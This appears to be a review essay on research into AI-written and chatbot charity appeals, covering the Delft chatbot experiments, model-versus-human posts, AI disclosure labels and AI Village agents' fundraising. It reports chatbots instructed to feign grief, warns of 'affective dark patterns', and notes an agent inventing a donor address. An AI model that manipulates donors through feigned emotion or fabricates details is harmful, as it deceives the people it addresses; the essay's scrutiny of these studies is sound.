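Optimism led people to rate Alex as more trustworthy, competent and benevolent, and less risky, and to feel closer to it. Genç and colleagues suggested that people may judge an AI system's trustworthiness separately from whether to do what it asks. That explanation may be unnecessary, because the greater trust could have raised gifts by a worthwhile amount without the experiment detecting it. A rough 95% interval for the effect of optimism on gifts runs from €0.17 less to €1.37 more.

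More surprisingly, people who saw no picture gave the most, an average of €5.77, compared with €5.18 after the happy picture and €4.42 after the distressing one. Only the difference between no picture and the distressing picture was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that pictures in general reduce giving. It also used only one picture of each kind, and a different animal, or a photograph of a real one, might have had another effect.

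Genç and colleagues offered several explanations. People may have felt that the picture was trying to manipulate them and resisted, as Brehm's theory of reactance would predict. They may have found a polar bear clichéd, or noticed that the image was artificial. Or people who saw no picture may have imagined the animals for themselves and become more involved. The researchers found some support for resistance in the messages to the pessimistic Alex, where participants who had seen the distressing picture used fewer words of sadness than those who had seen none. But the questionnaire asked whether people felt they had to be cautious with the chatbot, and the pictures made no significant difference to how risky they found it, so if the pictures aroused suspicion, it didn't extend to Alex.

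### Eight versions of Alex

In the 2026 experiment, Genç and colleagues dropped the pictures and varied three aspects of style. They randomly assigned 360 people to the eight versions of Alex described earlier, which covered every combination of optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The authoritative versions made statements, asked no questions and said "we", while the submissive ones apologised, hesitated, asked questions and said "I".

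The instructions were extreme. The researchers told the submissive, emotional and pessimistic version to sob when talking about dead animals and to describe how their suffering had destroyed it emotionally. They also told it to believe that "donations won't matter because it's too late" while still asking for a donation. This pessimism changes the case for giving as well as the tone. People in the experiment who believed more strongly that their donations make a difference tended to give more, by €0.73 for each point on a five-point scale. Saying that it is too late may therefore undermine the appeal, even if the grief is moving.

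Gifts did not differ significantly across the eight versions (p = 0.07). When Genç and colleagues pooled the versions to test one aspect at a time, they got these results.

| Comparison | p-value | Share of variation in gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic or optimistic | 0.05 | 1% |
| Emotional or rational | Above 0.1 | 0.6% |
| Authoritative or submissive | Above 0.1 | 0.05% |

The researchers had predicted that the optimistic, authoritative and emotional versions would raise more, but none of these predictions held. Emotional appeals may even have worked less well than rational ones, since of the eight versions, the two that raised the most were both rational and the two that raised the least were both emotional.

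The result for pessimism is weaker than its p-value of 0.05 suggests. The unrounded value is about 0.053, just over the usual threshold for significance. If no aspect of style had any effect, at least one of three such tests would give a result this strong about 15% of the time. The second donation question, in which people divided €10 between two charities, doesn't make the finding more convincing, because one pessimistic version received the largest share but another was among the two that received the smallest.

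A difference that explains 1% of the variation corresponds to a standardised effect size of about 0.2. The 2025 experiment found an effect of nearly the same size in favour of optimism, so averaging the two leaves almost nothing. (The 2026 paper says in places that the earlier study found more giving after optimistic messages, but that difference was not significant.)

Still, if pessimism had the same true effect in both experiments, results this far apart would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred, so some difference in the set-ups may have mattered. Two thirds of the 2025 participants had just seen a picture, though the gap in favour of optimism was widest, at €1.00, among those who had not. Alex could write up to 150 words at a time in 2025 but had to stay under 50 in 2026. The 2025 participants were also younger; 63% were under 35, while the average age in 2026 was 45. The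 pessimistic instructions changed too, from stressing urgency to dwelling on death and loss. Neither experiment can show which of these differences, if any, was responsible.

### Less trust, larger gifts

In the 2026 experiment, people who trusted Alex more tended to give more, and people trusted the pessimistic versions less. This suggests that the pessimistic versions should have received less. The figures below show how much less, if each correlation reflected cause and effect.

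| Rating | Change with a pessimistic Alex | Extra gift per point | Implied change in gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (five-point scale) | −0.22 | €0.97 | −€0.21 |
| Competence (five-point scale) | −0.37 | €0.92 | −€0.34 |
| Own mood (nine-point scale) | −1.85 | €0.52 | −€0.96 |

The three amounts overlap and shouldn't be added together, but all of them are negative, and yet the pessimistic versions raised slightly more.

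These results are compatible because the correlation compares people and the experiment compares chatbots. For example, one person might rate the optimistic Alex 4 for trust and give €6, while another rates it 3 and gives €4. Of two people who talk to the pessimistic Alex, one might rate it 3.5 and give €6.50, while the other rates it 2.5 and gives €4.50. With either chatbot, an extra point of trust goes with an extra €2. But on average, people trust the pessimistic Alex half a point less and give it 50 cents more. Pessimism can reduce trust in a chatbot and still raise gifts if it also gives people another reason to give.

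One such reason could be that the pessimistic versions made the need look greater. Their messages described extinctions and failed conservation projects, and a donor can take such news seriously without liking the chatbot that delivers it. The trust questions were mostly about the chatbot, such as whether people could depend on it completely, so people who gave low scores did not necessarily doubt the animals' plight. Genç and colleagues did not ask how urgent people thought the need was, which would have been the most direct test.

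They proposed instead that people gave in order to feel better, which psychologists call negative-state relief. A large review by Carlson and Miller (1987) found no support for this theory, but Cialdini and Fultz (1990), in *Interpreting the Negative Mood-Helping Literature via "Mega"-Analysis*, objected that various earlier experiments had confirmed it. According to a summary published by EBSCO, Carlson and Miller covered 44 studies of events that lowered people's mood, and the effect on helping depended partly on whether the event concerned the participants themselves or someone else.

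The Delft data don't favour the relief theory. In 2025, people who had seen the distressing picture gave the least, although the theory implies that they had the most distress to relieve. In both experiments, people who reported a better mood gave more. This link is hard to interpret because participants rated their mood after deciding on the gift. They were asked how they had felt during the chat, but if giving had cheered them up, they may have remembered the conversation as more pleasant than it was. A rating between the chat and the request would have avoided this problem.

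Even without chatbots, the charity appeals people like more don't necessarily raise more money. *Attitudes and donation behavior toward positive and negative charity appeals* (Erlandsson, Nilsson and Västfjäll, 2018) reports four studies of ordinary charity advertisements. People had a better opinion of the positive advertisements and the organisations behind them, but the negative ones raised more in two of the studies and at least as much in the other two. People expected well-liked appeals to raise more, but how much they liked an appeal poorly predicted how much they donated. These results make it more plausible that the pessimistic Alex really did have a small advantage in 2026, and less plausible that AI had anything to do with it.

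Genç and colleagues also warned of "affective dark patterns", designs that make users feel bad so that they comply. Their experiment shows that a chatbot can make people feel worse within three minutes. It doesn't establish that this makes them give more, since the difference in donations was barely distinguishable from chance and the earlier experiment tended toward the opposite result.

### Why the link with empathy doesn't show that style works

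In the 2026 data, giving was most strongly related to situational empathy. Each point of empathy on a five-point scale was associated with an extra €1.89 in giving, and empathy accounted for 23% of the variation in gifts, far more than any aspect of style. The 2025 figure was similar, at €1.96 per point. A fundraiser might conclude that a chatbot should use whatever style arouses the most empathy.

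The 2026 experiment does not support that advice, because the eight versions did not differ significantly in how much empathy people reported. Even if empathy caused the whole €1.89 difference, a style would have to raise empathy by about a quarter of a point to add 50 cents to the average gift.

It probably isn't. Someone who already loves animals will feel more for the charity and give it more, whichever version of Alex they talk to. Genç and colleagues measured people's general tendency to empathise before the chat, but their analysis of situational empathy and gifts did not adjust for it. The order of the questions is also a problem, because participants rated their empathy after the donation questions, and a person who has just offered €8 may feel obliged to report a lot of sympathy.

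The questions also make a strong correlation likely. Only one of those listed in the paper asked whether participants felt sorry for the animals. The others asked whether they could see things from the point of view of the charity or its organisers. Someone who agrees with all of these is close to saying they support the charity, so it isn't surprising that they would donate.

In 2025, people who saw no picture did report more empathy. Gifts were €0.97 lower among people who had seen a picture, and Genç and colleagues estimated that empathy accounted for €0.47 of that difference. But here too, participants rated their empathy after choosing the gift, so the estimate can't show whether the picture first reduced their empathy or their willingness to give.

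### Pessimistic or emotional?

The comparison between emotional and rational versions only works if participants could tell the two styles apart. In the manipulation check by Genç and colleagues, about a quarter of participants failed to recognise whether Alex was emotional or rational, and most of these errors came from people who talked to a pessimistic and rational Alex. Of these people, 49% called the authoritative version rational and 38% called the submissive version rational, compared with over 80% for an optimistic and rational Alex. More than 90% of people recognised the pessimistic and emotional versions as emotional.

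So among the pessimistic versions, the comparison was largely between a chatbot that nearly everyone found emotional and one that many people did not find rational. This could easily have shrunk a real advantage for either style. The authority comparison had a similar flaw, since fewer than a quarter of participants recognised the submissive style when Alex was optimistic.

O'Keefe's objection to such checks applies here, since the emotional versions did use many more emotion words, however readers perceived them. The result therefore shows that telling GPT-4o to be emotional did not noticeably raise gifts. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when readers perceive one appeal as emotional and another as calm.

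The instructions made the two aspects harder to separate. The full prompt published in the paper gives the model example words for sounding pessimistic and for sounding emotional, and "bad" and "hate" are on both lists. The words on the emotional list, such as "afraid" and "sad", are all unpleasant.

The emotional versions expressed joy when they were optimistic and grief when they were pessimistic. If grief raises gifts and joy lowers them, the two effects could cancel out when the versions are pooled. Genç and colleagues tested whether the effect of emotional style differed between the optimistic and pessimistic versions and found no significant differences. But with about 90 people in each of the four groups, they could only have reliably detected a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. That is three times the overall difference between pessimism and optimism.

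### Small effects and imaginary money

The simpler comparisons weren't very sensitive either. The smallest effect that the 2026 experiment could reliably detect was about d = 0.3, which is a little over €1 out of €10 if gifts varied as much as they did in 2025. Genç and colleagues attributed their null results to conditions that weakened the effects rather than to a lack of statistical power. But the experiment would probably have missed an increase of 50 cents per person, which would matter a great deal to a charity that sends a million messages.

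Nobody gave or lost any money in either experiment. Genç and colleagues acknowledged this, but argued that the differences between versions should carry over to real donations even if the amounts don't. Fitzgerald's work on hypothetical stakes implies that this is true only if using real money changes giving equally for every version. There is some reason to doubt that for a mournful appeal, because people can offer imaginary euros for free to stop feeling bad, but may prefer to close the chat if they have to pay real ones. The participants also couldn't leave early, since they had agreed to talk to Alex for three minutes.

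Neither experiment included a neutral chatbot, so even if the difference in 2026 is real, optimism may have lowered gifts by making the problem seem under control, rather than pessimism raising them. A better test would include a neutral version and separate a message's outlook from the feeling it expresses. For the imaginary shelter, four further versions could do this with the same facts and the same request.

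| Outlook | No feeling expressed | Feeling expressed |
|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | With enough donations, we can house all 40 families this winter. | We are overjoyed that, with enough donations, we can house all 40 families this winter. |
| Bleak | Without enough donations, we will turn away 40 families again this winter. | We are heartbroken that, without enough donations, we will turn away 40 families again this winter. |

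The power formula given earlier implies that detecting an effect of 0.2 for either outlook or feeling would take about 784 people across the four versions, more than twice as many as in either Delft experiment.

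## Donation appeals written by a language model and by people

Caffier and colleagues ran two experiments, publishing their plans before they collected the data, to test whether a charity would raise more if a language model wrote its appeals instead of a person. The Delft experiments could not show this because they compared versions of the same chatbot. In both of Caffier's experiments, the model's appeals raised more than people's, but by less than a third of a cent per appeal. The model's appeals also expressed more positive emotion, but the experiments can't show that this was why they raised more.

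### Six posts and ten cents

Before dividing the ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves, participants read six posts in the style of X (formerly Twitter), each for a different American cancer charity. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had written three and people had written the other three, but participants didn't know this.

The human writers in the first experiment were 16 students trained in the behavioural sciences. For the second, Caffier and colleagues reused the model's posts but paid 164 ordinary Americans to write the human ones, and offered an extra $10 to the writers of the ten posts that raised the most. Both the people and the model could use emotional language, and every post had to stay within 280 characters.

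| Average per post | Against trained writers (658 readers) | Against lay writers (642 readers) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's share of the bonus | 14.2% (1.42 cents) | 13.3% (1.33 cents) |
| People's share of the bonus | 12.7% (1.27 cents) | 10.5% (1.05 cents) |
| Difference | 0.15 cents | 0.28 cents |
| Model's persuasiveness rating (1 to 7) | 5.09 | 4.81 |
| People's persuasiveness rating (1 to 7) | 4.84 | 4.46 |

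At these rates, a post by the model would bring in one extra dollar for about every 670 readers in the first experiment and every 360 in the second. The model raised 12% and 27% more, respectively. Its advantage was clearer in readers' ratings than in their donations. In the first experiment, d was 0.23 for ratings and only about 0.1 for donations.

None of the human writers were professional fundraisers, who might have written stronger appeals. In the first experiment, 16 students wrote 300 posts, or about 19 each. The statistical analysis accounted for differences between readers and between charities, but not between writers, so a few weak writers might partly explain the result. The second experiment largely addresses this problem, because its 164 writers wrote about two posts each and the model still did better.

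### When one charity's gain is another's loss

Because the bonus is fixed, someone who gives seven cents to one charity has at most three left for the other five, so the six gifts aren't independent pieces of evidence. A standard analysis that treats them as independent can misjudge how likely the result is to be due to chance.

Caffier and colleagues therefore calculated what share of each donor's total went to the model's three posts. This share would average 50% if there were no difference between the writers, but it averaged 52.7% in the first experiment and 55.3% in the second. The model's share exceeded the human writers' share by 5.3 percentage points in the first experiment (95% interval 0.9 to 9.7) and 10.6 in the second (4.5 to 16.7). The model still had an advantage, then, when the analysis accounted for the shared budget.

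This check can't show that the model made anyone more generous, because every participant saw both the model's posts and people's. Suppose a reader would normally give two cents each to charities A and B. Charity A starts using the model to write its posts, and the reader now gives 2.5 cents to A and 1.5 to B. The measured difference is one cent, although charity A gained only half a cent and total giving stayed the same. If charity B then starts using the model too, both may be back at two cents. Testing whether model-written appeals increase total giving would require showing some participants only the model's posts and others only people's.

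### Appeals tailored to the reader

A model can write a different appeal for every donor at almost no cost, which would be valuable if tailoring worked. Caffier and colleagues sorted participants into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each participant saw two generic posts, two written for their own group, and two written for a group unlike theirs. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would see two posts written for young, non-religious, left-leaning women.

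In the second experiment, well-matched posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for mismatched ones. In the first, well-matched posts did not do reliably better than generic ones, though they did do better than mismatched ones. The researchers suggest that tailoring worked better in the second experiment because the lay writers wrote for people like themselves. This explanation doesn't fit the model's posts, which were the same in both experiments. Tailoring them seemed to help more in the second experiment (p = 0.06) than in the first (p = 0.77), so the difference between the experiments may be due to chance.

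Mismatched tailoring hurt likes and ratings the most, and only for the model's posts. In the second experiment, readers rated the model's mismatched posts 4.55 for persuasiveness, compared with 4.94 for its generic posts. Its well-matched posts scored 4.93, so tailoring did not raise persuasiveness ratings even when it suited the reader. Ratings of the human posts hardly changed. Perhaps the model tailored its posts more heavily, which would have made a mismatch more obvious.

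### More positive emotion, but also longer words

Caffier and colleagues compared the texts on 21 measures, many of them from LIWC. The table gives some of the differences as d, where a positive number means that the model's texts scored higher. These figures do not measure effects on readers.

| Feature of the post | Model against trained writers | Model against lay writers |
|---|---|---|
| Average word length | 2.18 | 2.10 |
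| Variety of vocabulary | 1.47 | 0.86 |
| Positive tone | 1.22 | 1.03 |
| School grade needed to read it | 1.21 | 1.07 |
| Moral language | 0.86 | 1.09 |
| Analytic style | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Number of words | −0.44 | 0.70 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen post by the model was more positive than a randomly chosen human post about four times in five. The two groups of posts did not differ reliably in negative tone. So if emotion helped the model's posts, it was probably positive emotion, as in the hopeful shelter appeal, rather than the grief in the other one.

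But nobody varied the emotion while keeping everything else the same. The model's posts also had longer words, a wider vocabulary and probably fewer mistakes, any of which could have made a charity seem more professional. Word count is the only difference in the table that can't easily explain both results, because the model's posts were shorter than the trained writers' and longer than the lay writers', but did better than both.

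The combination of more emotion and more polish appears in crowdfunding campaigns as well as short posts. *To believe or not to believe?* analysed 1,800 GoFundMe campaigns, some written by people and some rewritten by AI, and found the rewrites more emotional and more analytical but less authentic. Marquette Today's *How AI can help — and hurt — when people fundraise* (2024), which appears to describe the same research, reported that the rewrites were 10.5% more emotional, 37% shorter and 15.4% less authentic. The authenticity score measures how spontaneous and unpolished the language is, not whether the story is true.

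A model can also redirect donations without relying on emotion. In *Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion*, 1,949 Americans divided $1 between their favourite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation, which the researchers considered highly effective. Compared with a control conversation, a model's evidence-based message raised donations to the foundation by 28.7%, and a dialogue raised them by 45.9%. The study didn't compare the model with a human writer, but its results make emotion a less obvious explanation for what Caffier and colleagues found.

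### Separating emotion from polish

*Building Persuasive Stories with Emotion Sequences* (Knight, Liu and Kornish, 2025) came close to testing emotion separately. The researchers had 40 medical appeals from GoFundMe rewritten to follow a particular order of emotions, such as starting sad and ending on a caring note, with the content otherwise unchanged. ChatGPT did some of the rewrites, ordinary people did some, and people working with ChatGPT did the rest. For ten of the appeals, the researchers also ordered "placebo" rewrites, using the same instructions without the parts about emotion. Readers then rated how moved they were on a ten-point scale.

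| Who rewrote the appeal | Sad start, caring end | No instruction about emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | +0.75 | −0.19 (not significant) |
| Person with the model | +0.70 | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Person alone | −0.58 | −0.55 |

A language model did not improve these appeals when it only polished them, but it made them more moving when it also followed an instruction about emotion. People writing alone made the appeals worse with or without that instruction, so comparing human rewrites with model rewrites would have confused the effect of the emotion with the writer's skill. Readers also said they would be more likely to donate after reading the model's sad-to-caring rewrites, whether or not a person had helped.

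Besides changing the emotion, the model sometimes added or left out facts. When Knight and colleagues excluded those rewrites, several of the gains for the model alone were no longer significant, but the gains for people working with the model remained significant. The placebo test was small, with 103 readers, and used only appeals that had been emotionally neutral before rewriting. Readers gave only ratings, not money.

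Knight and colleagues also showed why comparing texts after the fact is risky. Among 14,000 real GoFundMe appeals, those that began neutrally and ended in fear tended to raise less. But when the researchers had appeals rewritten to follow this pattern, readers found them more persuasive. The real appeals may have raised less because people write fearful endings when they already have good reason to expect their campaign to fail. Similarly, the positive tone of GPT-4.5's posts may only have accompanied whatever made them work.

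A cleaner experiment would start with one plain appeal by a person and make three more versions of it, one with better prose, one with more emotion and one with both. Independent readers would check that the facts had stayed the same. Each participant would see one version and decide how much of their promised pay to give. To detect an effect of d = 0.1 for either emotion or better prose, the researchers would need about 3,140 people across the four versions. To test whether emotion has a larger effect in better prose than in plain prose, they would need about 12,560, if the difference between those effects were also 0.1.

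### Professional fundraisers and donors' own money

A model did much better against professional fundraisers in conversation than Caffier and colleagues' results might suggest. The final experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* involved 18 fundraisers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants chatted by text with a fundraiser, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 trying to persuade them to donate, or with an AI about an unrelated subject. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The model raised 21.3 pence more per person than the unrelated chat, and the fundraisers raised 6.6 pence more.

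The researchers had told the model to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves rather than to be emotional. Participants still rated it higher than the fundraisers for stirring their emotions and for empathy. They also rated it higher on everything else the researchers thought might drive giving, so the emotion and empathy scores may reflect little more than a general feeling that the conversation was convincing.

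The fundraisers had to type every message from scratch, and they might have done better face to face. When participants received a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither the model nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

Letters produced no such advantage. Niu, Wang and colleagues found in *AI helps until you say it does* that letters written by AI and by people increased donations by similar amounts, whether or not the other had edited them, as long as readers weren't told that AI was involved. A model's advantage may come more from answering a donor's questions than from writing a better opening appeal, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

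A large trial with donors' own money was less encouraging. Fundraise Up, a company that runs online donation pages for charities, describes the trial in *AI-personalized upsell copy*. Before people complete a one-time gift, the page asks if they would like to give monthly instead. For 36 days in early 2026, about 108,000 visitors saw either the standard wording or one of two AI-written versions, one focused on the charity's brand and the other on its programmes. The company had predicted that the tailored wording would increase monthly giving by at least 5%, but neither version produced a significant improvement. The rate of monthly giving was 4.15% lower with the brand version than with the standard wording.

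The company gave no margins of error, so that drop may be due to chance. But it sells AI tools for fundraising and had little reason to publish a disappointing result, which makes the lack of a gain more credible. The result may not apply to other appeals, because these visitors had already decided to give and the AI tailored the wording to the charity rather than to the donor.

Tailoring an appeal can increase real donations when it changes which projects donors see rather than how the appeal is worded. *A field experiment in local personalization for charitable crowdfunding* randomly assigned nearly 160,000 donors to emails featuring projects either near their home or in the community they had last supported. The projects near donors' homes raised more.

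Much larger gains appear in marketing material. Giving Analytics' *AI-Powered Email Personalisation* reports that AI-written emails for a British charity, Muslim Charity, raised 4.1 times as much per email as standard ones sent during the same period. The AI used each donor's history, including whether they had given during earlier Ramadans. Unless the charity assigned the emails at random, the difference could be due to the donors, since people who gave last Ramadan are likely to give again whichever email they receive.

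## Giving when the donor knows that an AI is asking

Caffier and colleagues did not tell readers that a language model had written half of the charity posts. Persuading readers is harder for a charity that discloses its use of AI, because those who know that a machine wrote "we are mourning" may doubt that anyone is mourning. In several experiments, people who learned that AI was involved were less willing to donate or found sympathetic words less caring. But one research team found that a first-person plea raised more when it came from an AI than from a human.

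### "I need help" from a machine

Thomas Talhelm of the University of Chicago and colleagues at Renmin University of China report three experiments in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Fundraisers* (2025). They compared first-person stories, such as "I lost my home in the flood", with third-person ones, such as "She lost her home in the flood", and told participants whether a human or an AI was asking. Talhelm expected first-person stories to seem strange coming from an AI.

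*Who's asking?*, a summary by Talhelm's business school, Chicago Booth, gives the results of the first experiment. The 345 participants read about a seriously ill girl and could give her up to 100 tokens, which the researchers later converted into real money.

| Fundraiser | First person | Third person |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 69.8 tokens | 44.8 tokens |
| Human | 50.2 tokens | 74.7 tokens |

The AI's better version raised almost as much as the human's better version, and the gap of 4.9 tokens could easily be due to chance. Each fundraiser raised about 25 fewer tokens with the wrong perspective.

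Talhelm suggested that a first-person story from an AI helps because it presents a specific person in need and because readers are less suspicious of an AI's motives than of a human's. Participants did rate human fundraisers as more manipulative than AI ones after reading the same appeal. In the second experiment, 355 people read about a student who had lost her parents, and the differences in giving were associated with how much sympathy they felt, not with how credible they found the fundraiser. In the third, with 663 participants, the pattern disappeared when the appeal described an anonymous group of disaster victims.

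This explanation accounts for only half of the pattern. The third-person appeal also described a specific girl and gave readers no more reason to suspect the AI, yet it raised the least money.

The size of the effect is another reason for caution. If the four groups were about equally large, the standard errors imply a d of about 1 for each fundraiser. The first Rokia experiment also found a large effect, which did not replicate. Talhelm's team found the pattern again with other stories, but a replication by another team would be more convincing.

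Readers also presumably took "I" to mean the victim, since an AI can't fall ill or lose its home in a flood. The result therefore supports letting an AI pass on a person's plea, but is little evidence of how donors would respond to an AI that claims to be suffering itself.

### Chatbots with a name and a past

Giving a chatbot a personality did not help in a small experiment, *Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (Novozhilova, Huang and colleagues, 2024). In it, 76 students chatted with an animal charity's bot. Half met "Benji", which had a robot avatar and said that it loved animals and had worked for the charity for two years. The others met a bot with no name, picture or backstory. Each bot used either statistics or an emotional story about a cat whose infected leg rescuers had to amputate. A researcher in another room typed the replies from a script, so no language model was involved.

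Benji did not raise significantly more than the plain bot. People had a worse opinion of Benji than of the plain bot when the bots used statistics, but the difference was not significant when they used the emotional story. Novozhilova and colleagues suggested that people see machines as objective and so prefer a plain bot that gives facts. People may instead have disliked a bot claiming to love animals.

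The experiment had little chance of showing that personality raises gifts. Participants decided how much of a possible $10 raffle prize to give away, and 81.6% offered all of it. The average offer was $8.66, so if the plain bot raised that much, Benji could have raised at most $1.34 more per person. With 38 people per bot, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about $1.90 or more. The finding about attitudes is also uncertain, since it compares groups of about 19 people.

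*Legitimization of paltry favors effect and chatbot-moderated fundraising* (2024) tested a different way of applying pressure, with a larger sample of 609 people. They saw a fundraising chatbot with a human picture, a robot picture or no picture. Some received a standard request, while others also read that even a very small gift would help, which made them more willing to donate. For the imaginary shelter, this would mean adding "even £1 helps" to the plain appeal.

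The addition contains no emotional words, but it takes away the excuse of not being able to afford a gift. In the study, guilt, concern about self-image and a stronger sense of the charity's need all helped to explain the effect. People may therefore feel guilty about refusing even when a chatbot is asking, although the guilt could be towards the people in need. The study measured willingness to give rather than payments. A charity would also need to know whether donors who might have given £10 now give £1.

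### When people don't believe the label

Researchers studied openly artificial fundraisers before modern chatbots existed. In *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had 790 people talk to a program that followed a fixed plan and took many of its sentences from earlier conversations between humans. It asked them to donate some of their $2 pay to Save the Children, and 45% did. The name beside each of the program's messages was either "Jessie" or "Jessie (bot)".

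The label made almost no difference to whether people thought they were talking to a human. Of those who saw "Jessie (bot)", 36.1% thought so, compared with 34.3% of those who saw "Jessie".

Shi and colleagues therefore also compared people by what they believed. Those who thought Jessie was human were more likely to donate (odds ratio about 1.55). Personal questions, such as whether the participant had children, seemed to help only if people thought a human was asking. But the study did not assign these beliefs at random, so someone who enjoyed the conversation may have been both more likely to think Jessie was human and more likely to donate.

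Among people who believed the label they saw, "(bot)" lowered the odds of donating by about 40%. This comparison has a similar flaw. It keeps about a third of the people who saw "Jessie" and nearly two thirds of those who saw "Jessie (bot)", so random assignment no longer makes the two groups alike.

*Mind the Gap!* (2025), a study of charity advertisements, found that average donations in one subsample were 22% lower when people believed a language model had written the advertisement. Here too, people may have believed this because they disliked the text.

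### The same words with another author

Experiments on emotional support avoid this problem by assigning the label at random. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI replied to participants' emotional experiences, and participants were told that the reply came from either a human or an AI. When they thought a human had written the reply, they found it more empathic and supportive and felt better after reading it. The difference came mainly from responses that stressed shared feeling and care.

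Other experiments found a weaker effect. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked people to rate advice to a friend facing a break-up. In the first experiment, with 641 people, average ratings were slightly lower on every measure when the advice had an AI label, but the differences weren't significant. The researchers had excluded another 288 people who couldn't recall their instructions, so the label may have been easy to miss. In the second experiment, 500 people saw a label on every page, and the AI label lowered ratings of the advice's overall quality (d = 0.26) and of whether the author seemed to share the friend's feelings (d = 0.21). It did not significantly change ratings of whether the author understood those feelings.

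This pattern makes sense if an AI label matters most when a message depends on its author having a feeling. An AI can describe a problem correctly without feeling anything, but "I share your pain" is hard to accept from it. Policy arguments don't depend on the author's feelings, and *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) found that labels did not significantly affect how far such arguments changed the views of 1,601 Americans, even though nearly everyone who saw a label believed it.

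Labels may also matter less in a conversation. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a flattering chatbot. A basic notice that the chatbot was an AI did not significantly change how people perceived it. But people may have guessed that they were talking to an AI even without the notice, in which case it gave them no new information.

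Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let people choose whether a human or an AI would respond to a distressing situation. They chose humans more often, but rated the AI's responses higher when they did choose AI. A charity might similarly lose many donors who never open an appeal they know an AI wrote, even if the appeal is good.

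### What disclosure costs honest solicitors

None of these experiments on empathy included a request for money. Zhao, Zhou and Chen (2026), summarised in MarketSmart's *1 Fundraising finding*, tested how people respond when charities disclose that they use AI. When a Facebook appeal carried a note that AI had made its picture, clicks fell by about 25%. People were also less willing to donate when they learned that a charity used AI to write its appeal, or even for routine work such as choosing which donors to contact. They thought the charity was less sincere and cared more about financial targets.

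The loss disappeared when the charity explained that it used AI to cut costs and help more children. Disclosure also did no harm when a company, rather than a charity, used AI to promote a bag sold for a children's cause. So donors seem to have objected to what using AI implied about the charity's motives. Talhelm's participants, who saw AI fundraisers as less manipulative, were judging the fundraiser rather than an organisation's decision to use AI.

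The crowdfunding site Kickstarter began requiring creators to disclose their use of AI in August 2023. Wang and Liang (2026) estimated in *How to Disclose?* that the rule reduced the money raised by projects using AI by 39.8% and the number of backers by 23.9%, using other projects over the same period as a comparison. The loss was larger when the disclosure had a very positive tone. In a separate experiment, such a tone made people suspect that the creator was being deceptive about AI, and they then thought the creator less competent.

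A charity can't use the 39.8% figure to predict how much it would lose. Kickstarter backers usually expect a product, and may worry that AI will make it worse. If backers were turning against AI projects anyway, the estimate would also include some of that change.

Fraudsters can hide their use of AI, as the researchers did in the simulated romance scam, and a legal duty to disclose it won't stop someone who is already willing to break the law. If disclosure makes emotional language less effective, it will weaken appeals from honest solicitors but not from fraudsters who hide the AI.

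Concealing the AI can also backfire if people become suspicious. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the name "Jessie" and suspected a bot were the least likely to donate. Rubin and colleagues found that responses labeled as human seemed less empathic to people who believed AI had helped write them. Such suspicion can also hurt a fundraiser who wrote the request without AI.

An honest charity can use emotion without pretending that a machine has feelings. The shelter's chatbot could write, "I'm an AI writing for the shelter. The staff who turned away 40 families last winter are still upset about it." This message describes real people's feelings, whereas "I'm an AI, and it breaks my heart" attributes feelings to the chatbot. The findings on labelled empathy suggest that describing the staff's feelings would be safer, but those experiments did not compare the two approaches.

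### AI agents that raise money

In AI Village, a project by AI Digest, language models control their own computers and share a chat room while the public watches. Four of these agents spent 30 days in 2025 raising money for charity, for about two hours a day. According to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*, they raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. The total was 28.3% of their $7,000 goal. Their final appeal, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, listed 17 supporters for Helen Keller International and 9 for the Malaria Consortium, so supporters gave about $76 each on average.

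The final appeal included a deadline and the words "we need your help", but the help was for the campaign, and the agents did not claim to be in need themselves. JustGiving's *Claude's fundraiser for Helen Keller International*, a donation page in the name of one of the agents, mainly emphasized cost-effectiveness, stating that vitamin A supplements could save a child's life for $3,500.

Practical problems probably limited the total more than the wording did. Reddit suspended one agent for being a bot, and the agents spent much of their time writing documents and progress trackers. One agent drafted a thank-you email to donors and made up the address.

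A second campaign, for Doctors Without Borders in 2026, raised $510 from 17 donors, according to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*. The goal was $5,000. The agents made a 29-page website, two games and a poem, but they needed approval before contacting people uninvited. *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*, a post by one of the agents (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026), describes this as a strict rule from their human administrators. The charity and the rules had changed since 2025, so the lower total doesn't show that the appeals had become less persuasive.

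Several donors seem to have given partly because they liked the agents. On the donation page, *AI Village Turns 1* (2026), one called them "precious" and another wrote, "Anything that thinks is my brother." One gift came jointly from another AI agent and the person it worked for. But even a keen supporter complained that the campaign's thank-you generator felt like lying because the thanks didn't come from the agents.

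Universities have raised much more with AI fundraisers that they identify as AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can AI Raise Money and Not Replace Humans?* (2025) reports that, by the company Givzey's own count, its avatars raised $2 million for 50 institutions between October 2024 and July 2025. William & Mary's avatar, Wren, sends birthday and holiday greetings, and many donors wish it happy holidays in return. People aged 50 to 70 responded most, and only 0.1% of donors opted out.

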